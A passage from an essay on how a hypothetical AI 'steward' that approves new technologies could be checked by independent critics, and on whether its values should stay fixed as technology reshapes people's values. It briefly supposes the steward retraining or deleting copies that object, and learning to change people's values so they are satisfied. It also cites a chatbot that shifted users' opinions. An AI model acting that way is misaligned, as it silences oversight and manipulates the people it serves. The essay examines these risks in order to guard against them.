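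A critic with worse judgment can therefore be more useful than another copy of the steward. Suppose a panel of people with their own data is wrong about safety 20 per cent of the time, but its errors are unrelated to the steward's. The panel would catch four-fifths of the wrong decisions in the example, cutting the error rate from 5 per cent to 1. It would also object to a fifth of the correct decisions, and because 95 per cent of decisions are correct, about five in six of its objections would be mistaken. The order should treat an objection as a reason for delay and further tests, because a permanent ban would usually be wrong. It would also have to keep listening for decades to critics whose objections were usually mistaken. The panel's errors would stop being independent if its members had learned everything they knew from the steward.

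Internal critics also need protection. If the steward can retrain or delete any copy that keeps objecting, agreement among the copies is poor evidence that the steward is right. The order could put some critics under separate control, but the people controlling them would need enough skill and power to act on the findings.

### When a technology changes the standard

Every critic needs some idea of what counts as harm, and a technology can alter that idea. *Ethics from Within* (2019), by the philosophers Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek, examines how people talked about privacy in online discussions of Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a small display and a camera that Google began selling to selected testers in 2013. As people argued about what it would be like to live among such cameras, they gave privacy new meanings.

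Kudina and Verbeek conclude that Collingridge's dilemma covers values as well as effects. Early on, nobody knows how a technology will change the standards people judge it by. Later this becomes clearer, but by then the technology is harder to steer. They propose studying values while people are still working them out, as they did with Google Glass. This involves less guesswork than writing scenarios about future morality, though they describe the foresight it offers as modest.

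The study is better evidence that people reinterpret a value than that their standards change permanently. People who comment online don't represent the general public, and Google stopped selling Glass to consumers in 2015, before any new standard could become established. Millions of people have since bought camera glasses made by Meta and Ray-Ban. They may expect less privacy than people did in 2013, or may prefer cheaper and better-looking glasses.

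Older technologies have had lasting effects on people's views. In 1890 the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis argued for a legal right to privacy, partly because new cameras could photograph people without their consent. Ventilators later made it possible to keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped working, and in 1968 a Harvard committee proposed counting such patients as dead. AI may influence opinions more directly. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which a chatbot that helped people write also shifted their opinions towards the ones it suggested.

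Suppose the steward approves the device that lets people share moods. Thirty years later, hardly anyone sees the point of keeping a feeling to oneself. The users describe as a relief a change that the founders of the order would have considered a loss.

A steward with fixed values would side with the founders. The best reason for wanting such a steward is that a technology should not be able to win approval by changing the values used to judge it. Someone might invent an implant that makes people content with whatever happens to them. Everyone who had one would want to keep it, and a steward that judged by its citizens' current values would have to call the implant a success. It might even learn that changing people is the easiest way to satisfy them. Fixed values also let critics compare the steward's conduct with its original promises, which is harder if the steward may revise its aims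 and describe any failure as a change of mind.

The case for flexible values is that earlier generations were confident in values that turned out to be wrong. A steward built in 1700 to preserve the values of Europe's rulers would have protected slavery and treated votes for women as damage to society. Present values probably contain serious errors too, and a steward with fixed values would preserve them. MacAskill cites Max Planck's view that science usually advances as older generations die, and suggests that moral progress may also need new minds that form their views without too much pressure from older ones. People who have lived with shared moods also know something the founders did not. If a steward dismissed all their testimony as a product of the device's influence, it could never learn that the founders had been mistaken.

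Before deciding, the steward could compare the views of people who have never used the device, long-term users, and former users who have lived without it for some years. If only current users approve, the device may be causing their approval. If people still approve after giving it up and hearing the best objections, their new values deserve more weight. The implant would probably fail this test, while the rejection of slavery would probably pass, because people who have heard every argument for slavery still reject it. But the test requires some people in every generation to live without the device, and their values may shift too, because they live among its users.

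The steward itself may change people's values more than any device it approves. After two centuries of good government by a machine, people might no longer care about governing themselves. A steward with fixed instructions to preserve self-government would then have to force power on people who did not want it and no longer knew how to use it. If its values were flexible instead, it would respect their wishes, even when the last independent critics stopped working and no one replaced them.
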